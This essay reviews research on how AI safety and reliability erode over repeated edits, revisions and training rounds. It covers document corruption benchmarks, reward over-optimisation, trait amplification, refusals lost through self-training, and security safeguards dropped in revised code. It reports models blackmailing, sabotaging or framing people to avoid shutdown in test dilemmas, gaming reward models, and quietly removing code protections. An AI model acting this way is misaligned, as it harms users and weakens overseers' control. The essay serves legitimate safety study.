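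Grading with a rubric misses damage to anything the rubric leaves out. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by comparing the whole edited document with the original. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Each test uses pairs of edits that should cancel out, so a perfect editor would restore the original. For example, the model might be asked to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. Every edit takes place in a new session, where the model sees the current files and some irrelevant ones but no earlier versions. Ten of these round trips make a chain of 20 edits.

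For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks the document into its parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and the tips count for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score sharply.

All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, the highest average scores were 80.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 for GPT-5.4. These three lost about 25 percent on average, compared with about 50 percent across all models. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini reached 98 percent, the threshold that Laban and colleagues set for readiness, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

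Most of the damage was sudden, although the averages fell slowly. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss. With GPT-5.4, 13.9 percent of chains had a drop this large in the first round trip. If every round trip carried the same risk, 78 percent of chains would have had at least one by the end, but only 55 percent did. The gap may exist because some documents and edits are much easier than others, as with the mixture of programs described earlier. Most chains also repeated some edits, so a model was often given an edit that it had already handled well.

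Scores after two edits poorly predicted scores after 20. GPT-5 fell from 91.5 percent after two edits to 48.3 percent after 20, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1 to 64.1 percent. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four GPT models. Scores kept falling, though more slowly, and the best of the four models ended at 58.7 percent.

Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but only 59.9 percent on documents ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant files raised its main score from 71.5 to 77.8 percent. All four models tested with tools for reading files and running code did worse with them than without, by an average of 6 points, although the harness was basic.

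Edits that reorganised the whole document were harder than local ones. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with office documents, describes a similar failure, in which agents complete each local edit but lose track of the document as a whole.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly changed it, and a reviewer may find a wrong number harder to notice than a missing paragraph. Laban and colleagues also tried several general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, but none explained more than a quarter of the variation in the researchers' own scores. A loop that relies on a model to check its documents may therefore miss much of the damage.

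DELEGATE-52 doesn't directly measure a safety property. In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a response to public discussion of the paper, Microsoft Research presents the work as a way to evaluate reliability over long tasks. A model could alter an approval rule in a staff handbook during an unrelated edit, just as it could alter any other text. But it might take more care with an explicit rule than with the amount of butter in a recipe, and the benchmark cannot show how much more.

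The scores are also probably out of date. The GPT models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 percent in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026. Nobody seems to have rerun the experiment on newer models, so 25 percent probably overstates the damage the best current models would do.

### Why mathematical answers fare better

Repeated revision looks much better in experiments on mathematics. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters solve competition problems. A model wrote eight separate solutions to each problem. In each of four rounds, it continued or rewrote every solution, criticised the result and corrected it. The final answer was the most common one among the eight.

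On a set of 500 problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 29.4 percent with voting among eight unrevised solutions to 58.0 percent after revision. Most of the gain did not depend on the critiques, since accuracy was still 55.6 percent without them. A stronger model, trained specially for mathematics, rose only from 79.0 to 81.6 percent. Revision used far more computation than plain voting, and Bilal and colleagues did not compare the two with equal computation.

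Bilal and colleagues report that the majority answer often changed from wrong to right and seldom from right to wrong. Individual solutions were less stable, and for some models and rounds, corrections made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. On one geometry problem, five of the eight solutions ended with the correct answer of 28 degrees. Another had the correct answer after rounds two and three but changed it to 112 degrees in round four, and the critique did not identify the mistake. The majority answer was still 28 degrees, so this error did not appear in the majority-vote results.

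A critique of another solution to that problem contained a reference to a right angle that isn't in the problem and an equation that would make the unknown angle negative. The correction didn't use the equation and reached the right answer by a sounder argument. Bilal and colleagues present this as a successful critique, but it is closer to the useful revisions that Bai and colleagues saw after inaccurate critiques.

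More rounds did not always help. Using eight solutions per problem, the smallest model solved 10 of 40 problems with two rounds, 11 with three, 13 with four and 11 with five. Differences of one or two problems could easily be due to chance.

The low number of lost answers in this study is therefore partly a result of voting, which most revision loops don't use. A coding agent usually keeps one version of a program, and if it deletes a file, it can't undo the deletion by voting across eight runs. The individual solutions are a better comparison for a safety property in a single chain of revisions, and their results are mixed.

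The mathematics loop also differs from DELEGATE-52 by including the original problem in every round, so a model that loses the right answer can work it out again. In DELEGATE-52, once an edit changes 200 grams of butter to 800, nothing in the next session shows the old figure. The repair rate for such a loss is close to zero, and so is the fixed point. Constitutional revision is more like the mathematics loop, because each round repeats the user's prompt and names the harm to remove.

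Revision tends to improve a property when the instructions name it and the model can recognise a failure. Naming the property does not guarantee improvement. The essay rubric named depth and style, but GPT-3.5 soon stopped improving them by human standards, and Gemma and Qwen often missed harm they had been instructed to look for. When the instructions don't name a property, little prevents it from getting worse, as with the tone of the legal answers and the toxicity of the tweets.

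False criticism can do harm even when the instructions name the right property. An overstated critique does little harm to an answer that needs rewriting anyway, but it may prompt a model to change something that was already correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined agents that are told that correct work is wrong. Even after making full use of the available evidence, agents damaged correct work in 7.9 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.2 percent with Hy3.

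The criticism can also come from the agent's own notes. In one task, an agent had set two stock limits correctly, but its history contained a note that cast doubt on them and called for a check the agent could not make. Hy3 left the limits alone but opened a new high-priority ticket and did not close the original one.

None of these text experiments tracked a safety property over dozens of rounds. Chacón Menke and Phan ran one round, Bai and colleagues ran four, and Delage and colleagues ran one or four depending on the method. The essay loop ran for five rounds and the mathematics loop for up to five, but neither measured safety. Only DELEGATE-52 ran longer, for 20 edits and in some cases 100, but it measured content rather than safety. A more direct test would start with safe answers, ask for dozens of changes unrelated to safety, such as a shorter text or a friendlier tone, and check safety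 after each one.

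## Experiments on repeated rounds of training

Experiments on repeated training seem to conflict on whether it makes models less safe. In one, a well-known fault of RLHF shrank from round to round. In another, models that learned from their own outputs mostly kept or lost their quirks without exaggerating them. But models that trained themselves on coding tasks became less safe in every case. The results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each experiment carried over between rounds and whether the trait that faded was harmful or protective.

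### Reward over-optimisation

Training a language model with RLHF to raise a reward model's score improves its answers at first. With enough further training, the real quality of the answers levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising, which is called reward over-optimisation.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. The true quality of an answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points above average, and the other 2 points are error. If the errors spread three times as widely as the quality, the same answer is expected to be only 0.4 points above average in quality. Training tends to make the errors larger because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers, and the new answers look less and less like those.

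Larger errors explain why the gains shrink. Quality falls when the changes that raise the score also make the answer worse. Length is a common example. If a reward model has learned that longer answers tend to be better, the language model can get a higher score by padding its answers.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance in nats as KL divergence, the average natural logarithm of how many times more probable the trained model's answers are under its own weights than under the starting weights. The penalty slows over-optimisation but does not correct the reward model.

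### Repeating RLHF with fresh preferences

Iterated RLHF is meant to correct the reward model. After each round, people compare answers from the newest model, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and training begins again. The new reward model's training data therefore includes the kind of answer that the old one scored too highly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether this prevents over-optimisation or only delays it.

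Measuring over-optimisation requires a measure of an answer's true quality, which Wolf and colleagues simulated with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The reward models that learned from its labels had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, and the language model had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the language model then trained for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They kept the distance penalty weak, so that a move of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points.

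They compared several options for each of three choices:

- **Preference data.** The new reward model can learn from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample across rounds that keeps the total constant.
- **Reward models.** Training can use the newest reward model alone, the average score from all of them, the lowest score that any of them gives, or one model made by averaging their weights.
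- **Starting weights.** The language model can start from the original fine-tuned model (the base policy), from the previous round's result, or from a point between the previous round's start and its result.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from the base policy. By the fourth round, with a restart from the base policy each time, the score stayed positive at those distances regardless of how the experimenters combined the preference data. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed over the rounds. Pooling all the preference comparisons worked best, which fits earlier evidence that reward models trained on more data are harder to exploit. Combining several small reward models was no better than using only the newest one, though some combinations of larger reward models came close to matching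 pooled data.

Most of the improvement came within the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. The average scores did not show all of this over-optimisation. In every round, the distributions of the learned and gold scores grew further apart when the model was far from the starting model.

Restarting from the base policy was the most robust choice of starting weights. When each round continued from the previous result, the model over-optimised again in round two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that sampled their preference data in the same way but restarted from the base policy each time improved with every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference partly to falling entropy, because after long training the model's answers vary so little that a better reward model has few good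 alternatives to reinforce. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

However, the comparison confounds restarting with the length of training. A model that continues through four rounds has had 24,000 training steps since the base policy, while a restarted one has had only 6,000, so some of the damage may come from the longer training. Restarting also discards real improvements along with the exploits, so the model must make all its gains in a single round.

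The decline would not necessarily continue. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges on a stable reward model, which would stay the same if people retrained it on the answers it had encouraged. The theorem requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the language model's answers, a condition that reinforcement learning often violates.

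The gold score reflects general preference between answers, and the experiment didn't track any particular safety property. There is some evidence that the method can also remove a specific fault. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that repeatedly retraining the reward model suppressed an unwanted bias by the fifth round, but also lowered answer quality somewhat.

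### Training on a predecessor's outputs

Many developers now train models on text that earlier models wrote. If a model has a harmful tendency, its successors might learn an exaggerated version of it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this over many cycles in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

The experiments covered seven traits: misalignment (here, mainly harmful advice), misanthropy, sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone called "bliss", and pessimism about Nvidia's stock. Each run started with a model trained on a small set of examples of one trait. That model wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it.

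GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait and the coherence of the answers from 1 to 100, using 12 questions per trait. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait scored at least 15 points above its level in the first trained model. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to exceed the noise in GPT-4o-mini's scores. This threshold would miss a steady rise of 10 points, which might matter a good deal for a trait such as misalignment.

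Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, rarely amplified any trait. Each cycle started again from the initial model, so a trait could carry over only through the generated answers. Superstitious optimism grew in a run with 24 starting examples and 40 generated answers per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues kept the first trained model from the 24-example run and repeated the later cycles with ten new random seeds, none of the ten runs amplified the trait. In the same kind of test, five of ten runs amplified sycophancy. When they retrained the first model as well, no trait was amplified again.

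More data made the traits last longer but didn't make them stronger. With 250 or 1,000 generated answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles.

The second training method used free-form documents instead of answers to questions, to imitate training on web text at a small scale. The experiments tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs (4.4 percent) amplified a trait. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50. These cases of amplification were somewhat less fragile than those from supervised fine-tuning, since several persisted when the batch size or learning rate changed.

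Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The preferred answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as though users always liked the latest version better. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous weights, most clearly superstitious optimism and bliss, which became extreme in some runs. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

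Carrying the weights over could matter so much because the effect of each round compounds. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers show a trait, so the odds are 1 to 9, and each round of preference training doubles the odds. If the weights carry over, five rounds multiply the odds by 32 and the share reaches 78 percent. If every round restarts from the original weights, the odds double only once, and the share stays at 18 percent after any number of rounds. The self-rewarding loop analysed earlier also carries its weights over and concentrates probability further with each round. Imitation doesn't multiply the odds this way, because the new model is trained only to match the text it learns from, and it usually falls a little short.

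A distance penalty does not necessarily prevent this build-up, because a penalty with a moving reference point limits the size of each step but does not limit their total. The DPO experiments measured distance from the weights at the start of the current cycle. Wolf and colleagues also used a moving reference in the runs that started from an intermediate point.

When imitation did amplify a trait, the answers usually became incoherent. One model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, which a developer would notice at once. The effects of preference training were less obvious because coherence scores stayed fairly high, although the sentences became shorter. Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could grow in this way if users keep rewarding agreeable answers. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 makes this concern more than theoretical. However, the experiment assumed that users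 would always prefer the newest model, and real users might stop doing so once a trait became extreme.

### Self-training on tasks unrelated to safety

In self-training, a model improves by working on tasks that it sets or selects for itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured models' safety before and after self-training and found that it fell in every model tested.

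Four of the models had trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a single model invents coding puzzles and solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the results and determines the reward. This is close to the test missing from the experiments on text, because the puzzles have nothing to do with safety.

The table shows the percentage of safe responses before and after training. The first three benchmarks contain many kinds of harmful requests. RedCode-Gen contains requests for malicious code, and its figures are refusal rates.

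| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every comparison in the table shows a fall. Some of the falls would be unconvincing alone, since 4.5 points on HarmBench is only 18 of 400 answers, but SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 prompts. Scores on the general benchmarks fell by 3 to 12 points, while refusals of malicious code almost disappeared. Coding requests most resemble the training tasks, in which models were rewarded for producing code.

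Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 training steps, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the run. Brief safety training afterward raised the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original 64.0 percent.

Two other methods had similar effects. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model became less safe on a benchmark for agents after training on planning tasks in generated environments. SEAgent, a computer-use agent that practises on tasks chosen based on its recent failures, behaved unsafely in 55.3 percent of test cases after self-training, up from 39.5 percent. The rate rose in eight of ten categories. It rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent for phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent for CAPTCHAs. In one example, a user asked for help hiding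 a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The agent refused before self-training but complied afterward.

These experiments compare each model with its own starting point, not with a copy that trained for equally long on coding tasks written by people. The loss of safety may therefore come from narrow training in general rather than from the models setting their own tasks. The Absolute Zero models were also not very safe to begin with, since about a third of their responses on HarmBench were unsafe even though the requests used no special attack. Models that start out safer because of more thorough training might lose less of that safety, or they might lose more because they have more at the start.

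Shao and colleagues also found safety problems when agents accumulated memories, created or adopted tools, or optimised their workflows, none of which requires changing the weights.

### Why a fading trait can be good or bad news

The finding that traits mostly persist or fade is reassuring for unwanted traits, which are most of what Roe and colleagues implanted. But training also instills the habit of refusing harmful requests, and if that habit fades, the model becomes more dangerous. The declines that Shao and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with the idempotence result.

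The two experiments also differ in their prompts. Roe and colleagues asked their models open-ended questions that invited the trait to appear, so the next model had examples to learn from. With enough examples, a trait could last 20 cycles. The coding puzzles in Absolute Zero gave a model no reason to refuse, so it had no refusals to learn from. In the two-state model, this means the repair rate for a lost refusal was close to zero. A safety behaviour might last much longer if every round of self-training included some harmful requests and good responses to them, but neither study tested this.

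It is also unclear whether the refusals disappeared through neutral drift or selection. Refusing harmful requests made no difference to the score on harmless puzzles, which suggests neutral drift. But the training rewarded answering every time, so selection for a general habit of answering could have displaced refusal. The near-total loss of refusals on malicious code fits selection better but doesn't prove it.

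The table compares what each kind of training reset.

| Training | Weights at the start of a round | What else carried over | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF with restarts | Base policy | Preference data, in the best design from all rounds | Less over-optimisation each round |
| Iterated RLHF without restarts | Previous round's result | A sample of preference data | No recovery after round two |
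| Imitation of answers or documents | Initial model | Text by the previous model | Traits held steady or faded |
| DPO with restarts | Initial model | Preferred answers by the previous model | Mostly no amplification |
| DPO without restarts | Previous cycle's result | Preferred answers by the previous model | Traits grew |
| Absolute Zero | Previous step's result | Earlier puzzles | Safety fell |

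The pattern favours restarting, but a restart restores only what the starting weights contain. In the DPO experiments, the traits arrived after the initial model, so each restart removed them. Restarting therefore helps safety if the starting model is safe. But if developers add a safeguard in round three and restart from the original weights in round four, they lose the safeguard unless they keep the data used to train it. The best design in the iterated RLHF study reset the weights but pooled the preferences from every round.

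### Whether safety training outlasts later training

Developers who continue from existing weights need the effects of earlier safety training to survive further training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to pursue a goal or avoid being shut down.

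Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of such examples, totalling 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1 percent. A set of 3 million tokens did equally well, though it contained only conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas.

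Claude drafted each answer in that small dataset, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the final rewriting step, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19 percent. One round of revision under a relevant written standard accounted for most of the benefit.

To test whether the gains from constitutional training last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the three kept their advantage over the fourth. This shows only that the gains survive further training in the same direction, which is a much easier test than surviving 200 steps of training on coding puzzles.

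OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a similar experiment without the later safety training. One version of a model similar to o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and question answering.

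On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the first version was still the safest and the second the least safe, as expected. On more realistic chat tests, those two versions usually scored about the same, and on tests of agents the averages for all three were indistinguishable. The harmful documents thus had as little lasting influence as the good ones, and whether that is welcome again depends on the trait. OpenAI used only one kind of document and warns that other kinds might work better.

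Most of the chat scores improved during the reasoning training, although it included no safety data. This may not contradict the results for Absolute Zero, because the tests measured different things. The chat tests covered behaviour such as deception and compliance with written rules, in models that had never had ordinary safety training. Shao and colleagues mainly measured whether models refused harmful requests. Similar training could plausibly make a model more honest but less likely to refuse such requests, and a single "safety" score may hide that decline.

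Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This remark is about how broadly a safety behaviour applies, not how long it lasts, but the two are easy to confuse. If a safeguard works only in situations like its training examples, a later test in a different situation may seem to show that the safeguard was lost, when it never worked in that situation.

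Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on dilemmas like the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Developers therefore need to run the same broad set of tests before and after later training to tell whether that training has damaged a safeguard.

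## Experiments on security when a model keeps revising code

A program can lose safeguards when a model repeatedly revises it, even if the model itself stays the same. Two studies had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revise code over ten rounds, and both found that security flaws accumulated. The published percentages make the rate of accumulation look much more certain than it is, and results from newer models are mixed.

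### Ten rounds of requested improvements

Shukla and Joshi started with ten C and Java programs that performed security-sensitive tasks, such as validating login tokens or building database queries. Several scanners and an expert review had found no vulnerabilities in them. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or improve it in general. Nobody corrected the code between rounds. The study's 400 samples are successive versions in 40 chains, which started from only ten independent programs.

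After each round, the researchers ran the scanners again, reviewed the code by hand and rated the severity of each flaw. Versions averaged 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Based on these averages, the growth slowed from roughly 0.7 extra flaws per round to 0.4, although Shukla and Joshi describe it as accelerating.

In one chain, the original program used parameterised database queries, but this safety invariant failed in round two. After a vague request for improvement, GPT-4o simplified the queries and dropped the parameters. By round four it was building queries by joining strings, and by round ten the program had several injection vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run database commands.

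The study's best-known figure is a 37.6 percent increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This is hard to interpret because the starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The comparison may be with round one, but Shukla and Joshi don't state the base or report the number of critical vulnerabilities in each round. They found only 87 across all 40 chains and ten rounds, so the percentage must be based on small counts.

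Requests for better security led to the fewest flaws, 38 of 387, but they still made the programs worse over ten rounds. About a fifth of those 38 were cryptographic mistakes, which often arose when GPT-4o replaced standard library functions with its own versions or used outdated methods. The code became more secure overall in 27 percent of the security-focused rounds, mostly in the first three. Since the programs were supposed to have no flaws at the start, either the initial review missed some or the researchers counted extra protections as improvements.

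Vulnerability counts rose with code complexity (a correlation of 0.64). When complexity increased by 10 percent, the count increased by 14.3 percent on average. The link remained after Shukla and Joshi controlled for the round number and the kind of request. But their regression overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 400 versions as independent observations, although each version revises the one before and they all come from ten starting programs. The link also doesn't show that keeping code simple would prevent the flaws.

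Some decline was almost inevitable, because the programs started with no known flaws, and repeated revision can't realistically be expected to settle at that level. Some flaws came from new features rather than from the loss of an old safeguard. For example, GPT-4o added password recovery to the token checker, and the new feature leaked information. The counts don't separate these two kinds of flaw, and no human programmers made the same changes for comparison.

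### More programs and other models

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen et al., March 2026) used a similar design with 24 short programs in Python and Java. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, which gave 96 chains of revisions. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, detected more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7 percent of the chains.

| Request | Flaws found by Shukla and Joshi (critical) | Chains that got worse in Chen and colleagues' study |
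|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 (29) | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 (37) | 38.2% |
| Vague request | 67 (14) | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 (7) | 28.6% |

Both studies found the most damage after requests for features and the least after requests for security. But they used the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence about other models.

The percentages from Chen and colleagues are also approximate. With 24 chains for each kind of request, every percentage should be a multiple of 1/24, but none of the four is. For example, the figure for security requests is 28.6 percent, while 7 of 24 would be 29.2 percent. The four percentages average 41.0 percent, not 43.7, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

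They then ran 96 chains with each of three other models, counting only critical and high-severity findings. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5 percent for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3. These figures can't be compared with GPT-4o's 43.7 percent, which included minor findings, so they are not evidence that the other models were safer.

The average number of serious findings per chain rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3. The scanner therefore found no overall decline in security for two of the three models. On this measure the experiment is close to a null result, although Chen and colleagues present it as evidence that degradation is widespread.

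Claude Opus 4.5 also read the code for reliability problems, such as unfinished methods, and found more of them at the end than at the start in 42.5 to 52.5 percent of chains. These figures contain an error, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rate of 52.5 percent is lower than its rates for both Java (62.5 percent) and Python (58.1 percent), which is impossible if the chains are the same.

### Losses that a scanner does not report

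Latent security degradation, which triggers none of a scanner's rules, is easiest to understand from code. This simplified example is based on the deleted validation function mentioned earlier:

```python
# Before
def find_user(db, name):
    validate_user_input(name)   # rejects long or malformed names
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))

# After a request to "simplify the code"
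def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The second version contains no known bad pattern for a scanner to find, because the question mark still keeps the name separate from the command.

In another case, the model responded to a request for better performance by replacing specific error handling with an empty block that silently discards errors. In a third, the user asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model left the permission check in the program but added a path that bypassed it.

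Chen and colleagues measured these losses by having Claude Opus 4.5 count the security weaknesses in each program before and after the ten rounds. They classed a chain as degraded if the count rose. They don't report how much the count varies when the model reads the same code twice, so some of the apparent degradation may be noise.

They used this measure to compare several protections, with GPT-5-Nano as the model making the revisions:

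| Protection | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with latent degradation | Total lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Self-critique | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Scanner gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner and test gate | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

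The increase from 12.5 percent with no protection to 20.8 percent with a scanner gate suggests that the scanner made matters worse, but the strength of this evidence depends partly on how many chains Claude Opus 4.5 read. The scanner percentages require 96 chains (11.5 percent is 11 of 96), while all seven latent percentages fit either 48 or 96. Claude more likely read 48, because with 96 all seven counts would happen to be even.

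With 48 chains per method, the increase is from 6 to 10. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a difference at least this extreme would be 0.41 by Fisher's exact test. With 96 chains, the increase would be from 12 to 20 and the probability about 0.18. Chance could easily produce either difference. Both calculations treat the chains as independent, although many share a starting program.

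Chen and colleagues suggest that a passing scan encourages the model to attempt larger rewrites. Their data give little support for this, since the total number of lines changed was almost the same with and without the scanner gate. Adding tests to the scanner gate also brought latent degradation back to 12.5 percent, and the gate that used only tests had the highest rate.

A scan may flag nothing in code that has lost safeguards. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found a related problem when comparing techniques for improving generated code, with each given the same amount of computation. Feeding a code analyser's findings back to the model beat choosing the best of several attempts, but only on the issues that the analyser counts. For every model, a separate model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower.

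### Turning safeguards into hard constraints

The defence in the last row of the table, also called SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, borrows from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which a formal verifier produces an example of what went wrong for each failed program. Chen and colleagues replace the formal verifier with tests, a scanner and a list of protected code elements.

The system first searches the program for security-critical elements. It looks for functions with names such as "validate" or "sanitize", and for defensive patterns such as raising an error on bad input. It also traces code backward from dangerous operations, such as running a database command, to find checks with less obvious names. A library supplies invariants for each type of task, including the rule that all database queries must be parameterised.

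Each element becomes an "anchor" with a priority. The model receives the anchors along with the user's request and writes a candidate revision, which then faces four checks:

1. The program must pass all its tests.
2. The scanner must report no more serious vulnerabilities than in the previous version.
3. The numbers of lines added and deleted must stay within set limits.
4. All the hard anchors must still be in place.

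In the code example above, the function's name would make it an anchor, and the fourth check would reject the version without it.

When a candidate fails, the model gets the reason and can try again. If it runs out of attempts, the system keeps the previous version and moves on to the next request. The system also turns repeated failures into advice for later rounds, such as not deleting functions with "validate" in their names.

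With this defence, no round added a serious scanner finding, which was guaranteed because the second check discards any version that would add one. The guarantee covers only problems the scanner detects. Rounds under the two other gates that used a scanner also added none.

The 2.1 percent rate of latent degradation is more informative, because Claude Opus 4.5 had no part in accepting revisions. That rate could mean 1 chain in 48 or 2 in 96. If there were 48 chains, the improvement over the scanner gate is unlikely to be chance (a probability of about 0.008), but the improvement over no protection could be chance (0.11). If there were 96, the improvement over no protection would also be fairly convincing (about 0.01).

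Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the defence separately but did not report latent degradation for those tests, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the anchors. The full system completed only 77 percent of the requested changes, and some of its safety may come from making fewer changes.

The anchors can also be weakened or removed, even though they are called "hard constraints". The system lowers an anchor's priority or reduces it to a warning if revisions repeatedly violate it and the system eventually accepts the change. Medium- and low-priority anchors can expire once the code they protect has disappeared. The list of what must be preserved could therefore gradually change over a long chain of revisions, and ten rounds are too few to test this.

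### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated either ten-round experiment on the models that developers use in late 2026. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) reports that most security benchmarks still test single requests rather than repeated sessions. Several recent studies come close to repeating these experiments, but each changes something important.

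Agyekum and Santos (2026) describe *Does Fixing Break Security?* as a conceptual replication of Shukla and Joshi's work. They tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, on Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers and their settings. For up to five rounds, the model received error reports from a validator and a security scanner and tried to fix the problems. The average share of security checks passed rose from 73.2 to 82.6 percent, but in 13.8 percent of the 5,968 revision chains, at least one check that passed before a revision failed after it.

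A stricter count, which included only checks that went from passing everywhere in the program to failing everywhere, put the figure at 3.3 percent. That count would leave out a program in which one of two storage areas lost its encryption, even though the rule "all storage is encrypted" no longer held. But the broader count is too high, because it includes programs in which one storage area passed and the other failed both before and after the revision. The true rate of broken invariants is probably between the two.

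Every round of this loop names security problems, unlike most of the requests in the two GPT-4o studies. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, also found that naming the property helps. They gave five coding assistants, running models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.3, a checklist based on a US government standard for login systems. After the assistants audited their earlier code against the checklist and revised it, the code met more of the requirements than code from any single prompt. The experiment covered one audit and did not test whether the added protections would survive later requests for other changes.

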